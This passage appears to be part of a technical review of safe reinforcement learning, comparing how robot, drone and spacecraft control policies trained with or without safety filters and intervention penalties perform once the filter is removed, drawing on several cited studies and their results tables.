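| 3D | No filter, penalty for violations | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1 |

The 2D agents trained without the penalty depended on the filter. With the filter off, their runs lasted 176 seconds on average, less than the fastest trip possible within the speed limit. The penalty narrowed the gap between the success rates with the filter on and off, partly by lowering the rate with it on. It did not reduce speeding with the filter off.

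In 3D, the penalty worked, and agents trained with it did as well without the filter as with it and almost never broke the speed limit. For agents trained without the penalty, the success rate also changed little, from 0.50 with the filter to 0.44 without it, but they spent most of each unfiltered run over the limit. A test for dependence on the filter therefore has to count safety violations as well as completed tasks.

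Agents that had never trained with a filter showed a similar drop in docking success when it was turned off. The 2D agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty docked in 73 per cent of runs with the filter on and 27 per cent with it off. Nothing in their training had discouraged speeding either. Hamilton and colleagues attribute dependence to training with the filter, but in this task the missing penalty seems to have done more harm.

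Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best when run with the filter off. Hamilton and colleagues therefore recommend this method when violations during training are acceptable, as in a simulator. When training must be safe, they recommend training with a filter and a penalty for its interventions. The comparison is not quite even, because the penalty for a step over the speed limit was at least 100 times the penalty for an intervention.

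### How much was chance

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that whether an agent becomes dependent on the filter depends partly on its random seed. They cite the large standard deviations, but when each outcome is either success or failure, the standard deviation follows from the average. A success rate of 0.34 gives a standard deviation of 0.47 whether all ten agents succeed about a third of the time or three nearly always succeed and seven rarely do. The published averages do not show how many agents in each group became dependent.

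For each filter type, the researchers trained a new set of agents without the filter, so these sets should differ only by chance. In 2D docking, the four sets of PPO agents with a penalty for violations had success rates of 0.68, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.93 when run without a filter. Each rate averages 1,000 runs, but those runs come from only ten agents, so differences of that size between two other groups could also be luck. The comparison between filter on and filter off is more reliable because it tests the same agents twice.

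### Why explicit Simplex filters did best

The next table compares the four filter types for PPO agents with a penalty for interventions.

| Filter used in training | 2D docked: on / off | 2D steps over limit, off | 3D docked: on / off | 3D steps over limit, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 0.88 / 0.89 | 1 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 1 |
| Implicit Simplex | 0.73 / 0.46 | 148 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 1 |
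| Explicit minimal correction | 0.93 / 0.80 | 153 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 6 |
| Implicit minimal correction | 0.95 / 0.77 | 156 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 78 |

Only the explicit Simplex filter produced agents that flew safely without it in both tasks. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the data the agent collects under each filter. A Simplex filter intervenes later, so the agent explores more states near the limit and sees more of its own actions' effects. Minimal correction led to successful dockings earlier in training but produced more repetitive data.

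Another possible reason the explicit Simplex filter trained more independent agents is that it enforced the speed limit less well. Unpunished agents with this filter averaged −22.5 points in 2D with the filter on. A run that stays within the speed limit cannot score much below −3, so the spacecraft must often have been speeding despite the filter. If the punished agents also received the larger penalty for speeding, as the study's reward table implies, they had a much stronger reason to slow down than the intervention penalty alone gave them. With the implicit Simplex filter in 2D, the spacecraft kept to the limit, and about 108 interventions per run lowered an agent's score by only 0.11 points in total.

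The implicit minimal-correction filter in 3D intervened at essentially every step. With it on, agents from three different training configurations had exactly the same average run length and success rate, so the filter evidently controlled the spacecraft regardless of the policy's actions. This looks like a fault in this one filter's design or settings, which makes it weak evidence against implicit filters in general.

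### Learning from the corrected action

PPO agents did badly when the training data recorded the filter's action instead of the policy's, though this might seem a direct way to teach safe behaviour. Even on the pendulum, these agents needed about 28 interventions per run, and with the filter off they lasted 65 steps on average instead of 200. In docking they almost never succeeded, with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues blame a lack of exploration. Another likely cause is that PPO's calculations treat every recorded action as the current policy's choice, even when the filter chose it.

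Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found more mixed results in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, averaging over five algorithms on a simulated quadrotor. Training on the corrected action helped when the filter changed unsafe actions as little as possible, but hurt when it replaced them with random safe ones. Penalising interventions gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions with both kinds of filter, which supports Hamilton and colleagues' preference for a penalty.

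### What the study cannot show

The docking model is a set of linear equations with at most six state variables, and the agents observed every variable without noise. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each. A policy that works from camera images, or controls a machine with many joints, could depend on its filter more or less than these agents did. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues from the same research group later trained agents on a harder problem, with and without a filter that also protected the spacecraft's orientation, temperature and power supply.

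The study tried only one intervention penalty per task, so it cannot show whether a larger one would have made the 2D agents independent.

SAC adds little evidence about docking. Its agents docked in at most 11 per cent of runs in any group, even with the filter on, partly because the reward values had been chosen for PPO. The paper's evidence that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO is therefore weak. On the pendulum, where SAC did learn the task, the unpunished agents' averages imply that one of their 1,000 unfiltered runs failed, after seven steps. A test with a few dozen runs would probably have missed that failure.

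Exceeding a speed limit for one second is also less serious than a collision. In his dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hamilton (2022) calls the study "large, but not exhaustive" and asks whether training should treat these two kinds of limits differently. He also proposes penalties that grow with the severity of the violation.

### Later results

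Recent studies support the finding that training with a filter and no penalty is risky if the filter will later be removed. Yang and colleagues report the same pattern in the work behind their humanoid robot. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a minimal-correction filter prevented every collision. With the filter off, agents trained with SAC and no penalty all reached their goals, but 98.3 per cent of runs had at least one collision.

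Penalties were less effective in this setting than in 3D docking. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted the humanoid study's reward, which penalises interventions and unsafe movement. A single robot trained this way, with control over its acceleration, collided in at most 4 per cent of unfiltered runs, but teams of three collided in 23 to 67 per cent.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives partly contrary evidence about the value of filters in training. It covers controllers that save communication by waiting longer between updates. Training without the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait on all three test machines, from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole, and made control noticeably worse on two of them. A reward for stability did not make up for the loss. But the experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

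Gadipudi and colleagues also found a way to train policies that needed the filter much less. They generated artificial states in which robots were about to collide, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to copy it, so the robots never had to enter those states. They combined this with a learning algorithm designed to learn only from the actions the robots had carried out, including the filter's corrections. After training with both methods, robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 runs without the filter.

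Changing the algorithm alone cut the collision rate from 98.3 to 8 per cent, so learning from corrected actions can work with a suitable algorithm. But when the researchers put 16 robots in the arena instead of three, these policies collided in every run, while those trained with the full method collided in 7 per cent of runs. This difference fits Hamilton and colleagues' explanation for the success of Simplex filters, because in both cases the better policies had learned from more states close to danger.

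A policy does not inherit its filter's guarantee, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, but Gadipudi and colleagues prove a weaker one. Let h be a robot's spare distance beyond its safety margin, which the filter allows to shrink no faster than αh. If the unfiltered policy never exceeds that rate by more than ν, then

h ≥ −ν/α

at all times, for robots that control their speed directly. With α equal to 1 per second and an excess of 0.05 m/s, a robot can intrude at most 5 cm into its margin, however long it runs. The bound is useful only if the policy's errors stay small in every state it reaches, and larger teams reach states that training did not cover. Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but with twenty robots in random layouts, 3.3 per cent of runs included one.

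## A humanoid robot deployed without its training filter

Yang and colleagues removed the filter from a real robot, whereas Gadipudi and colleagues did so only with simulated ones. Yang and colleagues trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall, in simulation with a filter, then had the real robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs without one. Their method, CBF-RL, is the strongest worked example in favor of removing the filter, because they designed the training for removal and measured its drawbacks in simulation.

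The researchers removed the filter for three reasons. A humanoid has little onboard computing power, and its control cycles are short (20 milliseconds on the G1). Its estimates of its own state and surroundings are noisy, so a filter may correct actions that were safe. A filter can also make the robot overcautious if the policy wasn't trained to account for it.

### The correction and the penalty

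The training filter uses a control barrier function, h. For obstacle avoidance, h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, and the filter prevents the gap from shrinking faster than αh. If the gap is 1 m and α is 0.5 per second, the robot can approach at up to 0.5 m/s, so the filter reduces a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s from the policy to 0.5 m/s.

With a single constraint like this one, a formula can find the closest permitted action without an optimisation program. Let v be the proposed velocity and n an arrow of length 1 pointing from the obstacle to the robot. If n·v is below −αh, the robot is approaching too fast, and the filter outputs

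v_safe = v − (n·v + αh)n.

This changes only the part of the velocity that points at the obstacle. A robot moving at 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.6 m/s sideways keeps all its sideways speed. Yang and colleagues wanted a formula because they trained 4,096 simulated robots at once, and running an optimiser for each robot at every step would have been slow.

The filter alone would leave an unsafe proposal tied with its replacement, so they also added a penalty to the reward:

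min(n·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

The first term is the amount by which the proposal breaks the speed limit, −0.30 in the example. The second term depends on the size of the correction. With σ = 0.5, it is e^(−0.36) − 1, or about −0.30, for a total of about −0.60. In the navigation tests, Yang and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 100, so the robot would lose 60 points for this proposal. The most it could receive in one step for moving towards its goal was 20. The policy gains nothing by proposing a higher speed, since the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s anyway.

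Unlike the squared penalty that Markgraf and colleagues used, the first term gives ten breaches of 0.03 m/s the same total penalty as one of 0.3 m/s, so training also discourages small breaches.

The formula assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly, which a walking humanoid can't do. Even during training, then, the filter's guarantee holds only for a simplified model of the robot. Training also runs in short time steps, while the barrier condition assumes continuous time. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error is bounded and approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

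### What removal cost in simulation

In the navigation tests, a simulated robot had to reach a goal on a flat square without hitting obstacles or walls. Yang and colleagues trained policies in four ways and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often the policies reached the goal.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
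| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter from the best policy raised its failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues say the policy internalised safety, and it clearly did so more than the filter-only policy. But seven times as many failures is a serious drawback if the robot works near people.

The filter-only policy depended heavily on its filter. Without it, the policy did worse than one trained with no protection at all.

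With the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did only 0.8 percentage points better than the policy trained with the penalty alone. Luck in the choice of layouts could easily produce a gap that small. In a simulator, where collisions do no damage, the filter's main benefit was faster learning.

The filter made more difference when the researchers added random noise to the robot's motion, typically a fifth of its top speed. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty then succeeded in 99.0 per cent of layouts with the filter on and 91.7 per cent with it off, while the policy trained with only the penalty fell to 87.6 per cent. This is the study's best evidence that a training filter still helps after it is removed. However, the study reports only one success rate per method, with no spread across training runs, and in the docking study the random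 seed alone produced larger differences.

These tests do not show that sensor noise is a reason to remove the filter. The researchers disturbed the robot's motion, not its measurements, and the filtered policy lost no performance. To test the argument, they would have to add errors to the positions that the policy and the filter receive, then compare the policy with its filter on and off.

### On the real robot

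The G1's policy controlled the 12 joints of its lower body. A depth camera located the obstacles, and the robot avoided them even when its velocity command pointed straight at one. It climbed 14 cm steps made from wooden pallets, and concrete stairs outdoors. Indoors it also climbed 30 cm steps, on which it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without CBF-RL.

Yang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran, and they did not run the robot with its filter on for comparison. The trials show that an unfiltered humanoid can do these tasks, but not how often it fails or whether a filter would have helped.

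The stair-climbing task suggests a better reason for removing the filter than the three the researchers give: a filter may need information at run time that only the simulator has. In that task, h was the distance from the robot's moving foot to the face of the next step, which the simulator knew. The real robot could not see the stairs and judged them from the positions and movements of its own joints, so a filter would have had no distance to check. A policy can still learn from such information during training in simulation.

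*PAC-MAN* (2026), which applies CBF-RL to humanoid dodgeball, decides whether to keep the filter by the quality of the robot's information about the ball. According to the paper, a runtime filter can enforce the safety limits when that information is good enough, and otherwise the policy has to learn them. An unfiltered G1 using only its own depth camera and joint sensors succeeded on 95 per cent of throws.

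*HULK* (2026) also uses CBF-RL to train humanoids to push and pull objects while walking. It removes both the filter and the penalty at deployment. Without the filter's guarantee, a certifier would need separate evidence that the network is safe.

The two lead researchers on CBF-RL made the opposite choice the same year, on the same model of robot. In *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), they kept a filter running on the G1 while it walked among people. A small computer carried by the robot ran the filter 100 times a second, correcting the velocity command before it reached the walking policy. Limited onboard computing therefore did not rule out a filter for obstacle avoidance.

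The *SHIELD* trials do support the complaint about overcaution. An ordinary filter was designed as if the robot would follow each velocity command exactly, which a walking robot does not. Depending on its settings, it either let the robot hit an obstacle or made the trip take almost twice as long. The researchers kept the filter but adjusted its caution using a model of the robot's tracking errors, trained on about six minutes of recorded walking. With the adjusted filter, the robot got past the obstacle without touching it. A runtime filter also lets engineers add a new safety limit without retraining the policy.

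### SAILR: a bound on safety after removal

CBF-RL gives test results for the unfiltered policy but no limit on how often it can fail. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove such a limit for their method, SAILR, which aims to produce policies that need no permanent safety mechanism. They were considering filters that rely on resources available only during training, such as heavy computation for planning.

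SAILR needs a fallback controller and an estimate Q(s, a) of the chance of failure if the machine takes action a in state s and the fallback acts from then on. The filter intervenes when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, fallback) > η.

The filter blocks an action if its risk of failure exceeds the risk of handing over to the fallback at once by more than a threshold η. Suppose η is 5 percentage points. If the fallback has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the filter blocks an action with a 10 per cent chance of failure. If the fallback has a 60 per cent chance of failing, the filter allows an action with a 62 per cent chance, because taking over would hardly reduce the risk.

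After an intervention, the fallback brings the robot to safety, but the learning algorithm records a penalty and the end of the run, so the policy gets no reward from the rescue. Phan and colleagues used a similar arrangement for their pendulum.

With a penalty of 1, and small values of η and σ, the bound is

chance of failure without the filter ≤ Q₀ + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Q₀ is the estimated chance that the fallback fails from the usual starting states. σ allows for overly optimistic risk estimates, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible in the training environment. If η and σ are zero, the policy alone is as safe as the fallback, apart from ε. A second bound limits the loss of reward, which depends on how often the best policy would have triggered the filter.

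The bound is hard to use in practice. Wagener and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in their experiments, so dividing by 1 − γ multiplies η by 100. In one experiment η was 0.08, which makes the bound at least 8 and therefore uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1. A small learning error can have the same effect. The theory allows rewards of up to 1 per step, so with this discount factor the best return could be as high as 100. A policy that falls 1 per cent short of that has an ε of 1, and the bound is then no lower than 1, so it doesn't rule out certain failure. The bound also uses discounted failure probabilities, so failures late in a long run hardly count.

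The proof requires the risk estimates to be consistent with how the machine behaves under the fallback, and the environment to stay the same after training. The filter must also allow at least one action in every state where it blocks some, which Wagener and colleagues call a *partial* intervention set. Their rule meets this condition as long as the policy can choose the same actions as the fallback.

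A small example shows why that condition matters. A path earns 1 point and leads to a state where the filter blocks every action. The intervention one step later incurs a 1-point penalty, discounted to 0.99. The path is worth 0.01 points, so if the safe alternative is worth 0, the best policy takes the path. The fallback prevents failure every time while the filter is on, but the machine fails every time once the filter is removed. A penalty for interventions prevents this only if it is large enough to outweigh the earlier reward.

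Something similar probably happened in an experiment with a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A filter that predicted only the next step prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this filter sometimes intervened when the policy had no acceptable action left. Policies trained with a filter that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe without it. Larger penalties also made the policies safer but lowered their returns.

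### SAFTER: a cheap filter that looks ahead

Training with a filter that looks ahead appears to produce safer policies, but such a filter usually needs more computation. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, designed one that needs little enough computation to leave on. They trained a policy to steer the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, between obstacles. A separate walking policy, which they did not change, moved the legs.

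At each step, the filter predicts the path the robot would take if its commanded speed fell smoothly to zero. It checks the predicted distance to obstacles in 120 directions at 20 moments over the next four seconds, which makes 2,400 checks. It also checks the current distances, the limits on the commands, and whether the robot would end in a state where it could safely stay. Enforcing all these conditions separately would require solving a large optimisation problem.

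*SAFTER* combines them into a single number, a smooth version of the minimum:

−(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κcᵢ).

Each cᵢ is one safety margin, and κ sets how closely the result follows the smallest of them. The result is never higher than the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every margin is positive. The result can be lower than that margin, which makes the filter slightly more cautious than necessary. Because the filter has only one number to keep positive, it can compute the smallest correction with a formula like the one in CBF-RL.

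Cinun and Hu tested several methods on the training maps with their filters on and off. In the table, failures are collisions and falls, and the remaining runs timed out.

| Method | Success: on | Success: off | Failure: on | Failure: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 95.1% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| CBF-RL | 84.8% | 84.3% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Filter without look-ahead | 90.1% | 76.6% | 8.0% | 20.7% |

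CBF-RL worked as intended, since removing its filter made almost no difference. But a policy that doesn't depend on its filter isn't necessarily very safe. On average, SAFTER's policy failed about half as often without its filter as CBF-RL's did with one, although results varied widely between maps and training runs. SAFTER's policy still failed about 16 times as often without its filter as with it, so even a policy that does well alone can benefit greatly from a good filter.

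The researchers then tried three unfamiliar simulated maps, with each method's filter on.

| Change from the training maps | SAFTER success | CBF-RL success |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 98.8% | 61.2% |
| Medium | 88.6% | 46.2% |
| Large | 61.4% | 31.0% |

On a real Go2, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one layout and 23 of 30 on another. CBF-RL succeeded in 19 trials on the first layout and none on the second.

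These results favour SAFTER's combination of policy and filter, but they do not show how either policy would perform alone in an unfamiliar place, because Cinun and Hu report results without the filter only for the training maps. Engineers would need to test this before removing a filter. Cinun and Hu also compared their method with a version of CBF-RL on a different robot from the one CBF-RL's designers used.

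SAFTER's filter does not guarantee safety on the real robot either. Even with it on, 38.6 per cent of runs on the hardest map ended in a collision or fall. The safety proof assumes a simplified robot and a filter that acts continuously, but the real filter recalculates ten times a second and checks only selected moments. It also can't account for obstacles hidden from its sensor or for errors in how the legs carry out commands.

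Another experiment suggests that training should depend on whether the filter will be kept. SAFTER normally includes a small penalty for corrections. Without that penalty, success with the filter on rose from 88.6 to 94.4 per cent on the medium map and from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent on the hardest, but fell from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent on the easiest. Penalising corrections can prepare a policy to run without the filter, but may make the policy and filter perform worse together if the filter is kept.

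### How long a filter takes

Computing time is a weak reason to remove the obstacle filter in CBF-RL. Given the obstacle's position, the filter's correction takes about ten multiplications. The policy's network has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, so the connections between those layers alone take more than 160,000 multiplications. The G1 was already locating the obstacle with its camera, so keeping the filter would not add that work.

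More demanding filters can be fast too. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) timed one on an electric motor drive, which needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The table compares it with SAFTER and with two slower ways of applying the same look-ahead conditions.

| Filter | Measured time | Time available |
|---|---|---|
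| Motor drive | 0.028 ms at worst | 0.15 ms |
| SAFTER | 2.5 ms on average | 100 ms |
| SAFTER's combined condition, with an optimiser | 5.7 ms on average | 100 ms |
| The same conditions enforced separately | 30.5 ms on average | 100 ms |

All four run within the time available, but Cinun and Hu measured them on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a robot's own computer would probably be slower. The slowest version would also take longer than the G1's 20-millisecond cycle. SAFTER's correction takes only 0.1 ms. Most of the remaining time goes to predicting the path and combining the margins, so a faster optimiser would not help much.

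Some humanoids already run filters that solve an optimisation problem. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes one on Unitree's H1, whose controller has 2.5 ms for each step. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes another, which applies 76 constraints to the speeds of 14 arm joints to keep a tool away from three fixed zones. Once the robot has located the zones, the filter reads the arm's position from its joint sensors and needs no new camera images, so noise in later images can't trigger a false correction. Any error in the zones' original locations would remain.

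A safety filter needs a limit on its worst-case computation time, because one late answer could cause an accident. General-purpose optimisers improve an answer repeatedly and may have no fixed limit on the number of steps. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact method for filters with one safety constraint and limits on each motor. The method needs at most two steps per motor, or 24 steps for a robot with 12 motors. It also detects when no permitted action exists, so engineers can distinguish that case from a software failure. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) also aims to avoid solving an optimisation problem at every control step.

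The delay before the machine applies the filter's output matters more at higher speeds. In 20 ms, a humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s moves only 1 cm, but a drone flying at 20 m/s moves 40 cm. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed to account for this delay. The filter starts a new calculation only when the safety margin or the difference from the intended command requires one, and early enough for the result to arrive in time. In a simulated spacecraft approach, it kept the spacecraft safe with fewer calculations than a fixed-schedule filter.

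The computation a filter requires is a stronger reason to remove it when the filter has to plan. The 16-step filter in Wagener and colleagues' running-robot experiment tried out many sequences of actions at each step, and each training run took 24 hours on a 64-core server. A small robot could not carry that much computing power. Its designers would have to find a check that needs less computation, as Cinun and Hu did, or show that the policy is safe enough without one.

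## Drone, robot dogs and robot arm: adding a filter after training

Engineers train many policies without a safety filter and add one only at deployment. The filter blocks dangerous actions, but it also changes how the machine responds to the policy, which can reduce performance. In experiments with a drone, robot dogs and a robot arm, researchers have measured this loss and tested ways to avoid it.

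### A drone with a filter that plans ahead

In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure-eight path. The limits on the drone's position were 5 per cent smaller than the figure-eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would exceed them.

At every control step, their *predictive filter* searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the drone within its limits and ends in a region where a simple controller can hold it safely. The plan must work for every error in the drone model up to a known size. In its basic form, the filter chooses the plan whose first command is closest to the one the policy proposed, and sends only that command to the drone. In the simulation, it planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead.

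Minimal correction can also cause chattering, when the policy keeps steering the drone toward the edge of the safe set and the filter keeps pushing it back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, warn that chattering can undermine the safety guarantee. If engineers measured the model's errors without such rapid changes of command, the real errors may be larger than the filter allows for.

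Their 2023 remedy was to change the filter. Instead of minimising only the next correction, it minimises a weighted total of the next M corrections:

Σ wⱼ ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1.

Here π(xⱼ) is the command the controller is expected to propose j steps ahead, uⱼ is the command in the filter's plan, and wⱼ is 0.85ʲ, so later corrections count less. Setting M to 1 gives the basic filter.

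The researchers tested this on a real Crazyflie drone with a conventional controller that would have flown it past its position limits. The drone swung back and forth near the limit by 16.3 cm on average with M = 1 and by 3.6 cm with M = 10. With M = 10, the filter corrected more than twice as many commands (194 out of 497, up from 76), but its largest correction was about a third smaller. To predict the later corrections, the filter has to simulate the controller, so it can't do this for a human pilot as it can for a neural network.

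### Training the drone's policy for its filter

The 2024 study changed the training instead, in three ways:

- The filter corrected the policy's actions during training.
- The reward fell by α times the square of each correction's size.
- Each training run began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

For comparison, the researchers trained policies without any of these changes and penalized some of them for each step outside the limits. They trained five policies for each setting and tested them from 100 starting points. The return measures how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250. The "jerkiness" column measures how sharply the commands changed, so lower values mean smoother commands.

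| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness, filter on | Training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

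Adding the filter to the policies in the first row lowered their return by about 10 per cent. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the filter keeps the drone off the parts of the path outside its limits. With the filter on, the policies trained with all three changes and α = 1 had a 7 per cent higher return than those in the first row, and their commands were less than half as jerky.

The advantage of training with the filter almost disappears against policies trained with a well-chosen violation penalty. Those policies came within 2 per cent of the best return and flew more smoothly than the policies with the best return. Returns typically varied by about 14 points across policies and starting points, so a difference of 4 points is weak evidence that training with the filter is better.

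In testing, no policy broke the limits with the filter on, but every policy broke them with the filter off. The policies trained with α = 1 also needed the filter to fly the path at all. Raising α to 10 preserved the return without the filter, but the policies still broke the limits.

*Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig) reports results for every combination of the three changes. Of the single changes, starting from safe states raised the return most, from 200.2 to 213.3, but it made the commands jerkier. Filtering the training actions raised the return only to 206.1 but reduced jerkiness from 16.4 to 9.5. Penalising the corrections that the filter would have made, without applying them, raised the return to 210.0 and reduced average jerkiness to 6.6. A policy can therefore learn to work with a filter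 that never changes its actions in training. However, without the corrections, the drone was outside its limits in 71.6 per cent of training steps, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

The filter also made each training step about five times slower. Policies trained with it needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, but still took roughly twice as much computing time. Needing fewer steps matters more when training happens on a real machine.

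On the real Crazyflie, the researchers flew each kind of policy five times with the filter on. The maximum return was 375.

| Training | Return | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20 per cent over training with neither a filter nor a penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger than in simulation because the real drone's filter was more cautious and therefore changed the policy's environment more. But the violation penalty again achieved most of the gain without a filter in training, and it gave the smoothest flights. A filter added after training probably has less to correct when the policy has already learned to avoid the limits.

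### Robot dogs that compete for a touchdown

A filter's interventions may hurt performance more when an opponent can exploit them. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, two simulated Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot moving faster towards its opponent is at fault.

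The researchers trained the filter before the competitive policies. To make the filter, they trained a fallback controller against an opponent that tried to make it fail, along with a network that estimates whether an action is safe. The filter searches for a safe action close to the one the policy proposes and uses the fallback if it finds none. The policies then trained by playing against each other and earlier versions of themselves, with every action passing through the filter. The researchers kept the same filter on during the tests.

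Four other methods handled safety without a filter in training. One ended a training episode at the first violation (early termination), and another subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward. The other two set a budget for violations. One enforced it by restricting each policy update, and the other by adjusting a penalty. The researchers tested all these policies without the filter and then with it. They also ran an asymmetric game in which one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

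Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the filter, then with it. The safe rate is the share of games in which the robot committed no violation.

| Training method | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe rate | Asymmetric: wins | Asymmetric: safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
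| Budget, restricted updates | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
| Budget, adjusted penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| Same filter in training and use | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter had the largest effect on the policies trained with an adjusted penalty. Their safe rate, the share of games without a violation, rose by 22.4 percentage points, but their win rate rose by only 7.4. Since a violation loses the game, preventing so many should have produced more wins. According to the researchers, these policies had not learned to work with the filter. In some states they repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, and the frequent corrections made them play worse.

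The filter reduced win rates more in the asymmetric game, where three of the four methods won less often with it than without it. The early-termination policies' win rate fell by 22.1 points, and they became no safer. The policies trained by restricted updates became safer and won more often, probably because they had been so unsafe to begin with.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of training with the filter, because the other methods also had different rewards or rules for updating the policy. The car-circling test in *FAITH* isolates this effect better, because it removed only the training through the filter. This more than halved the return and lowered the share of safe runs from 100 to 98.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled up the data the filter was learning from.

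The filter-trained dogs also played against a human, succeeding in seven of ten attacks and seven of ten defences. The early-termination policy succeeded in five attacks and six defences. These trials are a weak test of adding a filter after training, because the researchers did not run the other policies with a filter, and ten games are too few to distinguish seven wins from five.

Even with its filter, the winning method committed a violation in about a tenth of simulated games, so its learned filter was not strictly valid. The researchers never tested its policies with the filter off. They also did not penalize interventions during training, so the policies may have depended heavily on the filter.

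### A robot arm pushed off its familiar path

The robot arm's policy learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs robot movements. Engineers adapt the model to a task by recording a person steering the robot through it, then training the model to imitate the recordings. The model may behave unpredictably in states that the recordings do not contain.

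*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path.

The filter design comes from *VLSA* (2025). An image-recognition model locates the obstacle, and a depth camera measures its position and shape. The filter represents the obstacle and the robot's gripper as ellipsoids and uses a control barrier function to keep them apart.

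Suppose all the recordings show the gripper moving straight to the basket. If the filter pushes the gripper to the left of an obstacle, it prevents a collision, but the camera views and joint angles no longer match anything in the recordings. The model's next movement may then be useless, and the robot may fail to finish the task even though the way to the basket is clear.

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the recordings. Each model learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of one of three types:

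- *Normal* demonstrations took the direct path, with any obstacles out of the way.
- *Diverse* demonstrations followed curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacles.
- *Multi* demonstrations went over, to the left of or to the right of an obstacle that blocked the path.

The table shows how often the arm completed the task without a collision. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

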